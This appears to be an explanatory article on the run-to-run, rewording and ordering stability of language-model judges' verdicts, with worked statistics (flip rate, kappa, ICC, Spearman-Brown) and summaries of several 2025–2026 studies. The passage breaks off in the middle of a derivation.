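# The consistency of language models' verdicts on books, arguments and artworks

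## What it means for a verdict to be stable

People often ask assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether a novel is any good, whether an argument holds up, or which of two paintings is better. The answer is a verdict, and it is stable if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when someone asks again the next day, rewords the question slightly, or names the two paintings in the opposite order.

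Researchers began studying the stability of language models' verdicts mainly because they had started using the models as graders. A model used this way is called a judge model, or LLM judge (LLM stands for "large language model"). According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), rankings of competing models, public leaderboards and the reward signals that developers use in training all depend on such grades. If a second grading differs from the first, the difference carries over into all of these. A reader who asks an assistant about a book has the same problem on a smaller scale, and usually has only one answer to rely on.

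### One answer is one draw

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set the process out step by step. The model takes in the text so far, meaning the question plus whatever part of the answer already exists, and computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

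$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature, $T$, controls how random each draw is. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a low one concentrates probability on the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these scores, the leading token has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.45 at 2.

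Suppose a model is asked which of two books is better and answers with one letter, "A" or "B", where "A" has a probability of 0.8. Each run is a fresh answer to the prompt, with no memory of earlier answers. Someone who asks once will probably get "A" and can't tell from it that one run in five favors the other book. The distribution stays fixed from run to run, and each verdict is a single draw from it.

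Usually the verdict comes at the end of some sentences of reasoning, and then chance has more places to enter. If $x$ is the prompt, $v$ the verdict and $r$ any piece of reasoning the model might write on the way, the probability of the verdict is a sum over all of them:

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r)$$

Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer, including the verdict. When comparing two books, a model may choose A in a run that happens to open with A's prose style and B in a run that opens with the plot. The probability of the last token may be close to 1 in both runs, so it doesn't predict which book the next run will favor.

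### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

Setting a model's temperature to 0 removes random choice between tokens, but it does not guarantee that the same prompt will give the same answer every time. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs treat it as a special case and pick the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) names judge-model workflows among the many that rely on this method to give identical answers.

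The same prompt can get different answers because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ leaves 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A token's raw score is the result of very many additions. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of those additions. The scores for one person's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, this difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. Horace He rejects, for this case, the common explanation that parallel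 processors finish in an unpredictable order, because running the same batch twice gives exactly the same numbers.

Thinking Machines measured this effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched, though in a separate speed test the fixed version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller check on Qwen3-8B, which compared four batch arrangements with running the prompt alone. Only one diverged, at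 token 58, so the check shows that the effect occurs but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that fixing the random seed, the number that makes random draws repeatable, is not enough for full repeatability under greedy decoding, which makes no random draws.

Eighty different texts about Feynman need not contain 80 different opinions of him. Yagubyan offers some evidence on whether verdicts vary too. Two OpenAI judge models compared pairs of responses repeatedly, first at temperature 1 and then at 0. The share of runs that departed from the majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to server effects of the kind just described, but there may be another cause. The main experiment shuffled the order of the two responses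 between runs, and if the temperature-0 runs did so too, some of the remaining changes are due to order rather than to rounding.

Even if a model gave the same verdict every time at temperature 0, that would be weak evidence that the verdict was firm. When asked for a one-letter answer at this setting, a model gives "A" every time whether its probability for "A" is 0.51 or 0.99.

Some newer models restrict or ignore the temperature setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", and otherwise returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users cannot switch off that model's reasoning, so every verdict it gives can follow generated text that could differ from one run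 to the next.

### What counts as the same verdict

A verdict can be a score for one work, a choice between two, a ranking of several or a written review, and stability means something different for each. A score that moves from 7 to 8 has changed, but far less than one that moves from 7 to 2. A choice between two books either stays the same or reverses, though some studies also allow a tie. A ranking of ten books contains 45 pairwise orderings, and most of them can stay the same in a rerun while a few reverse. A written review will almost never repeat word for word, so somebody has to read both versions and decide whether the evaluation changed or only the phrasing.

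The form of a verdict affects how unstable a model looks. Yagubyan's judge models also scored each response separately 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The average gap between the two responses' mean scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but the same judges still picked winners when asked which response was better. Asking for a winner turns a near-tie into a win for one response, so when the winner changes, the underlying evaluation may have barely changed.

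Then there is the matter of what changed between the two askings. Three changes should make no difference:

- a rerun of the identical prompt;
- a paraphrase, meaning a rewording that leaves the task as it was;
- a new order of the works, where a difference would point to position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it stands in the list.

The paraphrase needs care because a similar question can have a different meaning. Many people would answer yes to "Is this a good novel?" and no to "Would you recommend this novel?" about the same book.

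Other changes are harder to classify. If a verdict on a book's prose improves when a famous name is attached, that looks like prejudice, because the name doesn't change the sentences. But a reader may reasonably hold that a satire's meaning depends on who wrote it, or that a painting's originality depends on who painted it and when. The reader's purpose can matter as well, since a good book for a long flight may be a poor one for a seminar. New reasons matter most clearly. If someone points out that an argument's second premise is false, the verdict on the argument ought to change. A verdict that changes on a rerun is therefore unstable, but if it changes after a new author's name, purpose or objection is introduced, one first has to settle whether the new information was relevant.

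If a newer version of a model gives a different verdict on the same work when asked the same question, the change resembles a disagreement between two critics.

### Flip rate, kappa and intraclass correlation

A flip is a change of preferred work caused by a rerun, a rewording or a change of order. There are two ways to turn flips into a rate, and they give different numbers for the same data. Yagubyan counts the runs that depart from the most common outcome:

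$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, and $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ are the numbers of runs that ended in each outcome. A model that picks book A in 80 runs out of 100 and book B in the other 20 has a flip rate of 20%. The alternative is to take two runs and ask how often they disagree. That happens if the first run picks A and the second B, or the other way round. With $p$ as the probability of A, the chance is

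$$D = 2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

The same model gives different verdicts in 32% of pairs of runs, which is the relevant figure for a user who asks twice. The difference between the two rates is easy to overlook. Yagubyan reports an average flip rate of 13.6% and concludes that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun. But that average implies that the chance of two runs differing is between about 14% and 24%, depending on how the flips are spread over the questions.

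Percentages of agreement have another weakness, which is that two runs will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each run had handed out the same proportions of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Suppose two runs each label 100 novels "good" or "bad" and agree on 80 of them. The kappa depends heavily on how generous the runs are:

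| Novels each run calls "good" | Both say "good" | The runs disagree | Both say "bad" | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| 90 of 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

Every novel judged bad in one of the two generous runs is judged good in the other. The runs agree on 80% of the novels only because nearly all the verdicts in both are "good". This effect matters when measuring consistency on anything an assistant tends to praise.

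Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, similarly warn that if one of two labels turns up 95% of the time, chance alone produces 90.5% agreement. They prefer a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle any number of runs, allow for missing answers, and treat a one-point disagreement as milder than a three-point one. (Fleiss' kappa is another related coefficient, for more than two sets of labels.) By convention, an alpha of 0.8 counts as good agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier also stress the difference between a judge's agreement with itself over several runs and its agreement with other judges. Researchers use the same coefficients for both, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing whose verdicts it compares.

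For scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{works}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{works}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, the square of the standard deviation. Yagubyan's study uses ICC(2,1), which counts any systematic difference between runs as noise. Suppose a model's average scores for a shelf of novels have a standard deviation of 1 point, and its score for any one novel varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. The ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. On a prize shortlist, where the novels are closer in quality, the same model's average scores might have a standard deviation of only half a point. The ICC would then drop to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, even though the model is exactly as noisy as before.

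Yagubyan's figures, 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, come from a set much like the shortlist, in which all the responses were good by design and average scores were above 9 out of 10. A more mixed set would probably have produced higher values. The variation between runs is more informative here. It was about 0.6 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way. By the same reckoning, the margin for the difference between two single scores is about 1.7 points, so an 8 for one response and a 9 for another, each from one run, is not enough to show that the second is better. Averaging over several runs narrows the margin.

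### Reliability and validity

All of these measures concern reliability, which is whether the judge gives the same verdict again. They don't establish validity, which is whether the verdict measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case the quality of the work. A model that gave every novel 7 out of 10 would be perfectly reliable, but its scores wouldn't distinguish better novels from worse ones.

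Rerunning a judge cannot expose an error that it makes every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared scores from nine people and two small judge models on 300 answers, using a scale from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score (1 would be a perfect match) and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical scores for 92.3% of the answers, with a correlation of 0.340. Disagreement among the people cannot explain the mismatch, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967. That is remarkably high, perhaps because the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and many were plainly bad. The judges are also small by current standards, so the figure of 0.275 should not be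 applied to a present-day assistant.

Random noise limits validity, because a score's correlation with any outside standard cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. At a reliability (ICC) of 0.58, the correlation can be at most about 0.76, even if the standard is flawless.

There is no perfect standard against which to compare verdicts on novels and paintings. Critics, prize juries and readers' ratings can serve as substitutes, but they often contradict each other. A researcher can still measure reliability without first deciding what makes a novel good.

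### From graders to conversation

Most of the evidence about stable verdicts comes from judge models evaluating short texts. Haldar and Hockenmaier used news summaries and chatbot replies, Yagubyan used 29 pairs of responses to everyday prompts, and Tiwari used GPT-2's answers. An assistant asked about *Middlemarch* works under different conditions, and it is hard to say whether they make its verdicts more or less stable.

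A judge model normally gets the full text, a list of criteria and an instruction to return a score or a winner. In conversation, an assistant has no criteria unless the user supplies them, and it may be relying on what it learned about the book in training, without having the text. Hydari and Iqbal note that a model's input can also include conversation history, stored memory and retrieved documents, so two people who type the same sentence may be giving the model different prompts. Differences between the answers they get would then reflect both chance and context.

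A book's fame probably also affects how stable a verdict on it is. Models learn from a century and a half of opinion about *Middlemarch*, which could keep their verdict steady from run to run, but there is no such body of opinion about a friend's unpublished manuscript. As estimates, flip rates from closely matched chatbot replies might therefore be too high for a classic and either about right or too low for the manuscript. The judge-model studies test neither kind of book. Flips can also go unnoticed because an assistant is free to hedge. It could answer "Both novels have their strengths" whether its verdicts split 50 to 50 between the two books or 80 to 20.

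## Studies that ask the same question again

The simplest way to test a verdict's consistency is to send the same prompt several times and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with models judging chatbot answers, news summaries and school essays. They found that the chance of two runs disagreeing ranges from about one in a thousand to more than one in four. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, but much of it depends on how closely matched the works are.

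### Choosing the better of two answers

In Yagubyan's study, two judges compared each pair of responses 50 times. The average flip rate, the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict, was 13.6%, but it was only 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan formed these groups by sorting the questions by flip rate, which guarantees some gap between them. But the median question had a flip rate of just 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions produced most of the flips. The judges were consistent on factual questions and role-play and less so on coding, writing and reasoning, but with only two to four questions in each category, these differences are not statistically significant. Shuffling the order of the responses may also have caused some of the flips.

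Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models (which anyone can download) three times each on the same material. In one task, the models judged, yes or no, whether a news summary was faithful to its article. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. The models were less consistent on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. They read two chatbots' answers and named the better one or declared a tie, with alphas of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively.

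Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. When three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs of Qwen3 disagreed on average on at least 38.7% × 2/3, or about 26%, of the comparisons.

In a third task, models scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy, but very inconsistent about fluency. This may be partly because most machine-written summaries are fluent, and alpha, like kappa, falls when nearly every score is high.

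The largest set of reruns comes from Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, which tested four judges at temperature 0 with the model version held fixed. Each judge compared answers from ten chatbots with a reference answer, ten times per comparison and always in the same order, so no flip can come from reordering. The prompts came from two widely used benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari's flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree:

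| Judge | Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) | AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These averages also combine many firm verdicts with a few very unstable ones. Gemini gave the same answer all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed with each other about 40% of the time. That rate would be only 20% if one run in ten dissented and 56% if the runs split evenly, so many of these comparisons must have divided the runs quite evenly. The four judges differed greatly in how often their answers varied, but on the comparisons where they did vary, each judge's disagreement rate was between 34% and 40%.

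All of these rates may be too low. Ayyagari took no steps to stop the cloud service from returning a stored answer to a repeated prompt, and any stored answers would have hidden some variation.

### Unstable verdicts, stable totals

No chatbot's overall win or loss against the reference answer changed in any of Ayyagari's reruns, and every judge kept the same chatbot in first place. This is what one would expect from adding up hundreds of separate verdicts. If $D$ is the chance that two runs disagree, the variance of a single win-or-loss verdict is $D/2$. For Gemini on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and ignoring ties, a chatbot's win rate should vary between runs with a standard deviation of about

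$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0529}{2 \times 805}} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 percentage points. A chatbot that wins 70% of its comparisons is in no danger of falling below 50%. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, however, had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. The difference between two such rates has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a lead of 0.3 points should reverse in slightly more than a third of reruns. With Gemini as the judge, it reversed in four out of ten.

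Less consistent judges changed more of the ranking. On Arena-Hard, more than half of all pairs of Sonnet 4.5's reruns had different sets of chatbots in the top three. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but at least 36% of its pairs still had different sets in the top five, because two chatbots were nearly tied for fifth place.

When someone asks an assistant to compare two novels, there is no such total to average out the noise. If the novels are closely matched, the relevant figure is nearer to Gemini's 40% than to its 5%.

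### The same verdict for different reasons

Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, had GPT-3.5-turbo mark 100 answers to factual questions as true or false, with the correct answer supplied in the prompt. Across five runs at temperature 0, no verdict changed, but the explanations did, often citing different facts for the same verdict.

When Badshah and Sajjad asked the model for a verdict without an explanation, 13% of verdicts changed between repeats, and agreement with human markers fell from a kappa of 0.95 to 0.72. This complicates the idea that longer answers are less stable because they involve more random choices. When the prompt includes the correct answer, different explanations can lead to the same verdict, and writing one may keep the model from choosing between two almost equally likely verdicts with its first word.

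This probably wouldn't carry over to novels, because a prompt about a novel contains no correct answer to lead different lines of reasoning to the same verdict. GPT-3.5-turbo is also the oldest judge in any of these studies.

### Repeating a score

Scoring each work separately removes the problem of order, so the ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77 from Yagubyan's scores are a cleaner test than the comparisons. These ICCs imply that noise accounts for 42% of one judge's score variance and 23% of the other's. Yagubyan also attributes 44.7% of all score variance to noise within questions, which is more than either ICC implies. This pooled figure probably counts some real differences as noise, such as those between the two responses to a question or between the two judges, so the ICCs are the better guide.

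Sunkavalli (2026) found much higher reliability in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered study, whose hypotheses and methods of analysis were fixed before data collection. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times at temperature 0.7, on the 0 to 1,000 scale of the country's national secondary-school exam. Differences between runs made up only 7.8% of the total variance. Setting aside differences in judges' average scores, this gives an ICC of about 0.91 for a single run.

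The two sets of judges had fairly similar levels of noise. A repeated essay score had a standard deviation of about 43 points, or 4% of the scale, while Yagubyan's judges varied by 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 7% of it. The material differed far more. Sunkavalli chose essays from across the whole range of human scores, while Yagubyan's responses were closely matched in quality.

Sunkavalli also measured how much of the noise came from the temperature setting by having 11 of the judges score 125 essays again at temperature 0. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model, and one judge gave the same scores every time at temperature 0. For the mid-priced and premium models the share was 44% to 61%, so roughly half of their noise remained. No judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between the two settings,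 so temperature had little effect on how harshly the judges scored.

### Why a steady judge can be a poor one

A model's scores can vary little between runs because it gives nearly the same score to every work. Suppose one model gives almost every poem 0 out of 10 for originality, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 both between runs and between poems. Another model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs but 2 between poems.

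| | Noise between runs | Spread between poems | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores almost everything 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.50 |
| Uses most of the scale | 0.5 | 2 | 4 / (4 + 0.25) ≈ 0.94 |

The first model's scores vary one-fifth as much from run to run, but it is much worse at telling one poem from another. Run-to-run variance means little unless it is compared with how much the judge's scores differ between works.

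The same thing can happen at the top of a scale. Ayyagari also had the four judges score each MT-Bench answer separately, from 1 to 10. Gemini's scores averaged 9.58 and Sonnet 4.6's averaged 7.64. When two chatbots' scores were compared, the leader changed between runs (counting any move into or out of a tie) on 5.4% of opening questions with Gemini as judge and 14.7% with Sonnet 4.6. Gemini may have looked steadier partly because so many chatbots repeatedly tied near the maximum. But these ties can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku's scores averaged 7.90 and the leader changed on only 0.7% of questions with Haiku as judge.

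Haiku shows that a judge can be consistent and still give scores far from people's. It was by far the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's study. In Sunkavalli's study, it was the harshest of 11 judges on 1,400 English essays. On average, it scored them lower than two trained human raters did, by 31% of the scale. The two raters differed by about 1%. The studies used different tasks, so they don't show that Haiku is also harsh on chatbot answers.

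### The age of the judges

Most of the high flip rates come from small or old models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were the cheaper models in their families, and Haldar and Hockenmaier used only open models that were small enough for them to run themselves. In their study, results improved from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3, which might suggest that models' verdicts are becoming more consistent.

Ayyagari's results for two versions of Claude Sonnet are mixed. On Arena-Hard, the newer Sonnet 4.6 had a lower flip rate than Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% against 5.2%. But on MT-Bench the leader changed more often under Sonnet 4.6, on 14.7% of opening questions against 12.2%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which Sunkavalli tested, are the newest judges in these studies. None of the studies covers Claude Opus 5.5 or other models of its generation, so the current flip rate of a leading assistant is unknown.

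### Averaging several runs

An obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. If a model picks book A with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that A wins a five-run vote is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.8$, the majority vote of five runs gives the more common verdict with probability 0.94. If two people each take a five-run vote instead of asking once, their chance of getting different verdicts falls from 32% to about 11%.

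Voting helps much less when the model is almost evenly divided:

| Chance of A in one run | A wins a vote of 5 | A wins a vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 55% | 59% | 63% |

If the model picks A 55% of the time, it would take about 240 runs for the majority vote to favor A 94% of the time. Yagubyan's data show the same pattern. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. On average over all 29 questions, three runs were enough to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 unstable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were too few for 95%. In such cases the model may have no clear preference, and reporting the split is more informative than reporting only the winner.

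For scores, averaging $k$ independent runs leaves the differences between works as they were and divides the noise variance by $k$. Putting this into the definition of the ICC gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$ICC_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{works}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{works}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/k} = \frac{k \times ICC}{1 + (k-1) \times ICC}$$

With an ICC of 0.58, averaging five runs gives a reliability of 2.9 / 3.32, or about 0.87. Averaging three would give 0.81. Using five runs also raises the highest correlation that noise allows between the score and what it is meant to measure, from 0.76 to 0.93, though the actual correlation may be much lower.

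Averaging can make verdicts more accurate as well as steadier. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had models judge whether summaries were faithful, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy (averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries) from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. They also report that turning off random sampling reduces accuracy, but the evidence is thin because the drops were between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs.

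A majority vote across repeated runs improves accuracy only when the model is right more often than wrong. If it judges a particular summary correctly in 40% of runs, a five-run majority will be correct 32% of the time.

### Why averaging leaves bias untouched

A judge's score for a work can be broken into four parts:

$$s_{ir} = q_i + b + c_i + e_{ir}$$

Here $q_i$ is the score that work $i$ deserves, $b$ is the judge's general harshness or generosity, $c_i$ is its additional bias for or against that work, and $e_{ir}$ is the noise in run $r$. Averaging many runs shrinks only $e_{ir}$, because the other two errors are the same in every run.

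Sunkavalli's figures for the Brazilian essays show how large these errors can be:

| Source of variation in scores | Share of variance | Shrinks when one judge's runs are averaged? |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their set topics | 60.2% | No |
| Judges' general harshness ($b$) | 16.7% | No |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays and topics ($c_i$) | 15.4% | No |
| Noise between runs ($e_{ir}$) | 7.8% | Yes |

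Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays an average of 189 points below the human reference. Its root-mean-square error was 243 points after averaging three runs. Assuming its run-to-run noise was average for the group, the error would be about 246 points with one run and 242 with infinitely many. These figures treat the reference scores as correct, but they may not be. They came from essay-correction websites and don't include information about who marked which essay. The English essays had two trained raters, whose disagreement served as a benchmark. The best model's error was smaller than that disagreement on only one of the four essay sets.

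Human scores can be used to remove part of the bias. When Sunkavalli used 100 essays with known human scores to estimate each judge's harshness and subtracted it, the average error across the judges fell from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about individual essays, which no single correction can fix. Novels and paintings usually have no agreed set of scores for estimating even the general correction.

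The bias also changes from one version of a model to the next. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift too large to be due to chance in every pair, although the shift between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was only 19 points. Rerunning the older version many times would not have revealed these changes. The older version may also become unavailable. Partway through the study, the provider closed off access to Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored the Portuguese essays but not yet the English ones.

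## Experiments that reword the question or reverse the options

A judge model can give the same verdict every time it receives the same prompt and still change it when the prompt is reworded. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's reruns, rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. Its ratings matched 99.8% of the time when the prompts were identical, but only 79.2% of the time when the instruction was reworded. Reversing the order of two options can also change verdicts.

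These experiments are harder to interpret than reruns. A new wording may change what the question means, and a verdict that changes after a rewording might have changed on a rerun anyway.

### Five wordings of one question

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took instructions that researchers already use for judge models and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. For example, one paraphrase of the yes-or-no question "Is the response understandable?" asks, also as a yes-or-no question, whether the response is clear and easy to comprehend. They paired 12 datasets with suitable questions to get 33 combinations, and ran each with five wordings and five judge models, for 825 conditions. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, all at a temperature of almost 0.

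To find out how much the verdicts varied without any rewording, they ran a fixed prompt five times on 100 items per model. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89, close to perfect agreement. At a temperature of 0.7 it was only 0.39. Agreement across the five wordings, with the temperature back near 0, looked like this:

| What the judge assessed | Form of verdict | Average kappa | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
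| Whether evidence supports an answer | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | yes or no | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Whether a reply is specific | yes or no | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Whether a reply matches a reference in content | 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | yes or no | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
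| Overall quality of a response | 1 to 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.42 |
| Quality of a reply in a dialogue | yes or no | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.41 |

The mean of the eight averages is 0.40, so rewording the question near temperature 0 changed the verdicts about as much as raising the temperature to 0.7 without rewording it.

Subasic and colleagues also report a steeper fall, from 0.89 to 0.24, but they don't say which results they averaged to get 0.24. The 0.40 is easier to interpret. Each value behind it measures how well a single model's verdicts agree across five wordings, though it leaves out the judgments of summaries. The 0.24 lies between two other figures in the paper, 0.21 for yes/no questions and 0.28 for scales. Both are well below the averages in the paper's table for the same groups (0.34 and 0.46). One of the paper's charts pools agreement across models as well as wordings, so the lower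 figures may also reflect disagreement between models such as GPT-4o and Llama. For someone who consults one assistant, 0.40 is the better estimate of its consistency.

Even that estimate understates how stable the yes/no verdicts were. In 94.7% of yes/no cases, the original wording gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings. Kappa can still be low if one answer is much more common than the other, as in the earlier example where two runs called 90 novels out of 100 "good". Verdicts on a scale varied more. At least three of the five wordings gave the same score in only 58.7% of cases, and the original wording matched the majority score in 44.0%. If both percentages refer to all cases, the original wording matched the majority in about three-quarters of the cases that had one.

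No wording was clearly better than the others. On three datasets with human scores, the original wording ranked third or fourth out of five in its correlation with those scores, but the best paraphrase's correlation was at most 0.02 higher. Pairs of wordings that a language model rated as closer in meaning did not produce more similar verdicts.

### Did the paraphrases mean the same thing?

These results matter only if the five wordings set the same task, so Subasic and colleagues checked whether they did. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.93 out of 1 across pairs of wordings, while the overlap in vocabulary was only 0.38. Three people also rated whether the two prompts in each pair set the same task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for some differences.

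The original prompt for overall quality lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. One paraphrase lists coherence, informativeness and the user's needs, and another lists accuracy and completeness. A response can be accurate and complete without being creative, so a judge that scores it differently under these prompts may be following the instructions correctly. The kappa of 0.28 for this question therefore reflects both sensitivity to wording and sensible responses to different criteria.

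The prompts about interest have a milder version of the problem. The question in one is whether a reply is interesting, and in another whether it is "captivating and interesting", which is harder to satisfy. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that "clear and easy to comprehend" may imply a stricter standard than "understandable".

By contrast, the five prompts about correctness are very close to one another. In all five, the judge must look for every piece of information in the reference answer, allow extra detail and treat a stated possibility as a definite answer. Agreement still averaged only 0.47, though GPT-oss reached 0.85. So wording affects the verdicts even when the paraphrases are good, but looser paraphrasing may explain part of the larger drop on subjective questions.

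Subjective questions also produced steadier rankings in a different test. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models by the quality of their answers, using 100 answers per task, and compared the rankings under the five wordings. For factual questions, a model's position changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to fourth. For one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking was the same under all five wordings. A ranking depends on how far apart the models are as well as on how steady the judge is. If four capable models all answer most factual questions correctly, small changes in verdicts can reorder them.

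### Subtracting the judge's own noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues designed *JudgeSense* to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variance. Each judge answers the same item twice with one instruction and twice with another. The researchers take the rate at which verdicts match across the two instructions and subtract the rate at which they match when the instruction is the same.

Suppose a judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other. The chance that two verdicts agree across wordings is $\sum_k p_k q_k$. The chance that they agree within a wording, averaged over the two, is $\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right)$. The difference is

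$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

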